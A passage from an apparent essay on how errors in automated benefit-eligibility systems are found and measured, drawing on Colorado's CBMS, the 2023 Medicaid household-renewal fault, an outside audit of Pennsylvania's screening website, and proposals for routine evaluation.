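| System that decides claims | can appeal | receives the money and rarely complains |
| Advice tool | may never apply | applies, and the agency refuses |

The agency therefore mostly sees an advice tool's generous errors, because disappointed applicants come back to it. If the agency corrected only those errors, the tool would gradually become stricter. Citron's 2008 law article *Technological Due Process* makes a similar point about the US "No Fly" list. Officials would probably study the program if it let a terrorist board a plane, but not if it stopped a four-year-old. Citron argues that correcting only one type of error "tends to systematize bias".

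### The Colorado Benefits Management System

In September 2004, Colorado began using a new computer system, CBMS, to decide claims for food stamps, cash welfare and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. State programmers wrote the rules into decision tables, and the contractor EDS built the engine that applied them. Citron counts more than 900 incorrect rules between the launch and April 2007. One of them affected cancer patients:

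| | |
|---|---|
| Provision | Medicaid for women with breast or cervical cancer |
| Rule as encoded | refuse patients above income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised |
| Checks in place | a 20-day pilot in a few counties; caseworkers confirmed the system's results |
| Who found it | first discoverer unknown; the *Denver Post* reported it in May 2005 |
| How long it ran | until March 2007, almost two years after the newspaper report |
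| People affected | no separate count |

Other rules denied Medicaid to pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility", stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, and left phone bills out of household expenses. At least one error favoured claimants by giving food stamps to college students who worked less than the required 20 hours a week.

Citron's evidence includes the state's notes on corrections to the decision tables. A count from such notes leaves out wrong rules nobody had noticed yet, so the true number of wrong rules may be higher than 900.

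CBMS produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and benefit calculations. Citron cites a newspaper figure of up to 11,000 errors a month, or at most about 340,000 over 31 months. Many of the errors came from the incorrect rules, and others from wrong facts.

Both sampling and outcome rates showed that something was wrong. State auditors found at least one error in 72 per cent of a sample of food-stamp applications and in 41 per cent of a sample of Medicaid cases. The state's food-stamp error rate rose from 2.93 per cent before the launch to 7.42 per cent in 2005, when the national rate was 5.48 per cent. The 72 per cent and the 7.42 per cent must measure different things, because an application with any mistake counts towards the first figure even if the household received the right amount.

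These figures showed that the system was failing but not which rules were at fault. Officials had to work through the decision tables to find those, under pressure from lawsuits. The system kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision, and it could not list the people it had refused, so an auditor had no complete set of refusals to sample from. Caseworkers had also been entering fictitious data to get around known errors, with the help of 5,943 pages of official workarounds. A file completed that way can mislead anyone who checks it later, even if it led to the right benefit.

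Claimants also had little information to help them spot errors. Some notices gave no reason for a refusal, and one family received 71 conflicting notices about Medicaid in six months. Errors that overpaid claimants came to light through the federal government, which pays for food stamps and demanded more than $10 million from Colorado for the overpayments.

Citron thinks the incorrect rules might have stayed hidden if the failure had been less spectacular. This seems right, because officials searched the tables only after the system failed on a large scale. A single wrong rule in an otherwise sound system would not have caused lawsuits and headlines.

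### Medicaid renewals in 2023

States run Medicaid under federal rules and must regularly check whether each person still qualifies. They kept almost everyone enrolled during the COVID-19 pandemic and resumed full checks in April 2023. The rules require a state to first try to renew a person's coverage using information it already has, such as wage records. It may send a form only if that fails.

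The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, wrote to every state on 30 August 2023. CMS's *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023) explains that some states were testing whole households, although the regulation requires a decision about each person. (CHIP is a related insurance programme for children.) In the notation used for the heating grant, the difference is:

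```
Regulation   renew x without a form
               if available data show that x still qualifies

Encoded      renew x without a form
               if available data show that everyone
                  in x's household still qualifies
```

For example, a mother and son may have an income of 180 per cent of the federal poverty level. In most states the limit for adults like her is 133 per cent or lower, while the median limit for children is 255 per cent. Wage records would already show that the son qualifies, so the state would have to renew his insurance. The faulty systems sent such households a form because of the mother's income, and if nobody returned it, both lost their insurance.

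| | |
|---|---|
| Provision | 42 CFR 435.916(a)(2), renewal from available information |
| Rule as encoded | renew automatically only if the whole household passes |
| Checks in place | states' own testing; federal oversight by CMS |
| Who found it | the US Digital Service, a federal technology team |
| How long it ran | start date unknown; states resumed full renewals in April 2023, and CMS wrote to them in August |
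| People affected | about 420,000 to 500,000 |

The fault was easy to miss because each step looked like ordinary procedure. A family that lost its insurance had failed to return a form, and parents probably blamed themselves. Families who did return it could keep their insurance and had no reason to complain. According to USDS's *Individual/household determinations*, Digital Service staff found the fault in several states while giving them technical help. NAMD, the association of state Medicaid directors, said the issue had "not emerged previously". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, was more critical. Its *Federal Oversight of State Eligibility Redeterminations Should Reflect Lessons Learned after COVID-19* (2024) describes breaches of long-standing requirements that CMS had failed to detect.

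On 21 September 2023, CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) reported that 30 states had the fault and that nearly 500,000 people would get their insurance back. GAO later gave lower figures of 29 states and about 420,000 people.

National totals would not have revealed the error, because the 420,000 were only about 1.6 per cent of the roughly 27 million people who, by GAO's count, lost coverage in 89 million completed reviews. Fewer than 20 per cent of people lost coverage in six states and more than 40 per cent in 12, but states also differ in their income limits and populations, so a high rate does not prove a fault. The share of people renewed without a form is a better warning sign because the household rule lowers it directly. *Spotlight on Medicaid Renewals Is Bringing Long-Standing Issues to Light*, from the anti-poverty organisation CLASP,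 notes that this share was below 15 per cent in some states.

CMS gave the states two weeks to test whether their systems decided for each person separately, and within about three weeks 30 had reported that theirs did not. Testers who know what to look for can find an error that general oversight has missed. But the states tested and reported on their own systems, so one that tested badly could have wrongly declared its system correct.

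USDS suggests a way to catch such errors before anyone loses insurance. Staff copy the system, load the copy with real data and run a month of renewals on it. A small separate script then does its own calculation and lists the people the copy wrongly dropped, and staff renew them before the real run.

Household testing was one of several faults. Northern Plains Independent, a regional newspaper, reports that 100,000 eligible people in Texas lost coverage, partly because of unprocessed forms and a miscalculation of how long coverage lasts after childbirth. GAO recommended that CMS document and implement changes to its oversight, and CMS agreed. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS sets Medicaid renewal compliance deadlines*, states have until 31 December 2026 to comply with the renewal requirements.

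### Auditing a screening tool from outside

An advice tool has no appeals to review and often no saved cases to sample, so an auditor has to create the cases. Escher and Banovic did this for "Do I Qualify?", a website on which Pennsylvania predicts eligibility for five benefits. The state had refused to release the source code. Their audit had four steps:

1. They built 68,983 test households, mainly from census survey data on Pennsylvania, and estimated facts that the survey lacked, such as total assets.
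2. A script entered each household into the website and saved the answers.
3. A researcher with degrees in law and computer science encoded the eligibility rules separately, working from hundreds of pages of statutes and manuals.
4. They compared the two sets of answers and looked for patterns in the differences.

The website did not ask for every fact that the law requires, so for two benefits the researchers wrote a strict and a generous version of the rules. The table shows how many households each method found eligible:

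| Benefit | Website | Researchers' rules |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidised child care | 0 | 3,198 to 4,641 |
| Free or cheaper school meals | 4,230 | 3,310 |
| Food assistance | 21,071 | 21,568 to 26,945 |

The child-care result is the most serious. The website refused every household, including at least 4.6 per cent that seemed to qualify. The researchers entered ten of the refused families by hand to check that their script was not at fault, and got the same answer each time. Monitoring would have caught this error easily, because a benefit with no eligible applicants looks suspicious even to someone who doesn't know the income limits.

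| | |
|---|---|
| Provision | Pennsylvania Code, title 55, chapter 3041, subsidised child care |
| Rule as encoded | unknown; every test household was refused |
| Checks in place | unknown |
| Who found it | two university researchers |
| How long it ran | unknown; they collected their data in September 2019 |
| People affected | unknown |

Most of the errors for school meals were in the applicants' favor. The website approved 939 households that did not qualify under the researchers' rules, and 334 of these had incomes of $100,000 or more. One family of five had an income of $828,500 a year, when the limit was $55,815. The website also refused 16 households with foster children, who qualify whatever the family's income, because it had no question about fostering.

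The website approved no household for food assistance that the researchers' rules refused, but it wrongly refused some that qualified. One cause was that it counted schoolchildren's earnings, which the law ignores. The researchers worked this out from a family of four in which the parents earned $39,000 and their 16-year-old son earned $5,000. The income limit was $41,200. The website refused the family, then approved it when a researcher changed the son's income to zero.

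The website wrongly refused food assistance to 2 per cent of eligible households if the strict version of the rules matches the law, and to 22 per cent if the generous version does. The true rate is somewhere between the two. More test households would not narrow the range, because the uncertainty comes from questions that the website never asked.

An audit like this can estimate what share of a state's households would get a wrong answer if they entered their facts correctly. It cannot show how many people used the website or how many users gave up on a benefit. It also cannot show how many misread a question, because the script made no such mistakes. Finally, it misses any error that the two calculators share. For food assistance, for example, a household means people who buy and prepare meals together. The website did not ask who did and treated everyone entered as one household, and the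 researchers' rules made the same assumption.

The error can also be in the second calculator. Pennsylvania's manual for cash assistance still described a benefit that had ended on 1 August 2019. If the researchers had relied on the manual without checking for later legislation, they would have counted correct refusals as errors.

### When the reviewer trusts the computer

Appeals and caseworkers' reviews can catch an error only if the reviewer is prepared to disagree with the computer. Citron argues that reviewers often are not, because of what psychologists call "automation bias", the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion instead of looking for information that might contradict it. Citron cites research, some of it from aviation, in which people relied on automated decisions even when they suspected a malfunction, and infers that the officers who hear benefit appeals probably favour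 the computer too. The inference is reasonable, but pilots work under time pressure with instruments that are usually right, while a hearing officer has time to read the regulation.

Citron's other evidence comes from benefit offices. In Colorado, California and Texas, caseworkers reviewed and finalised the computers' decisions, but vast numbers of wrong ones still got through. Colorado's caseworkers had noticed at least some of the errors, since they were entering fictitious data to get around them. Part of the problem there was that they could not simply overrule a wrong answer.

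Reviewers also need to know why the computer reached its answer. Citron imagines a woman of 60 who has lost her flat, spent two weeks with her sister and now lives on the street. Federal law counts someone staying in another person's home for up to 90 days as homeless, which can increase their food stamps. If CBMS does not treat her as homeless, the caseworker may have entered the stay wrongly, or a rule may exclude anyone who has stayed with relatives. The answer to a question about whether she was a "beggar", which no law required, may also have affected the result. Without a record of the rules applied, neither she nor the hearing officer can tell what caused the decision.

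An expert could examine the program, but courts are unlikely to pay for one. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 US Supreme Court decision, judges weigh the person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the cost of the extra procedure. If the heating grant is worth £300 a year and an expert costs £10,000, the expert is far too expensive for Ruth's case alone. But if 100 people are in her position, correcting the program is worth £30,000 a year to them. Citron therefore argues that courts should count the benefit to all future cases, since a corrected program costs almost nothing to run again.

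Claimants can expose errors when they have lawyers and access to the program's logic. In 2016, Arkansas replaced nurses' assessments of disabled people with an algorithm that set their hours of home care. It cut an amputee's hours because he had "no foot problems". According to Calo and Citron's *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), the agency and its partners admitted under cross-examination that they had missed errors the claimants had found, and that they often lacked the expertise to find them. A federal court stopped the agency from using the system.

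### Routine evaluation

Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluation as Due Process* that agencies should measure their systems' errors regularly rather than wait for cases like the one in Arkansas. A few plaintiffs cannot keep a system accurate when it decides claims on a large scale. Ho and colleagues see regular measurement as part of the legal duty to treat claimants fairly. *System Errors and Due Process*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, traces the idea to the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who proposed quality assurance for benefit decisions soon after the Supreme Court required hearings in 1970. The post adds that judges usually handle one case at a time and that even large agencies have little incentive to audit themselves.

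The strongest argument for regular measurement is how much it can reveal. Ho and colleagues cite federal figures for 2023 in which nearly half of food-assistance refusals were improper or lacked adequate notice. The figure includes correct refusals with poor letters, so it does not mean that half of the people refused were eligible. Human staff make many of these mistakes, so measurement also gives agencies a fair standard for judging a computer. An automated system in Michigan accused nearly 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, and 93 per cent of the accusations were wrong. The agency would almost certainly have noticed the problem if it had rechecked even 20 of the first accusations.

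In response to the objection that evaluation is too difficult, Ho and colleagues note that the US tax authority has long evaluated its telephone help lines, including the automated parts. They audited the chatbots that states offer to benefit claimants using only a simple method.

For a system that decides claims, the evaluators could draw separate random samples of refusals and awards, because a single sample may contain few of one kind. Someone would decide each case from the statute and the claimant's own account before seeing the computer's answer, to reduce automation bias. The evaluators could then estimate the error rate for refusals and for awards, but not for a group as small as Ruth's. They would also need an up-to-date reading of the law, which the staff who checked Australia's payment cancellations lacked.

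None of these samples includes people whom an advice tool has discouraged from applying. To reach them, the agency could offer a random selection of users a call with an adviser straight after the tool answers. Ruth could then mention that she still rents her flat. Some users would decline the call, and the agency could not assume that the tool's answers to them were as accurate as its answers to those who accepted.
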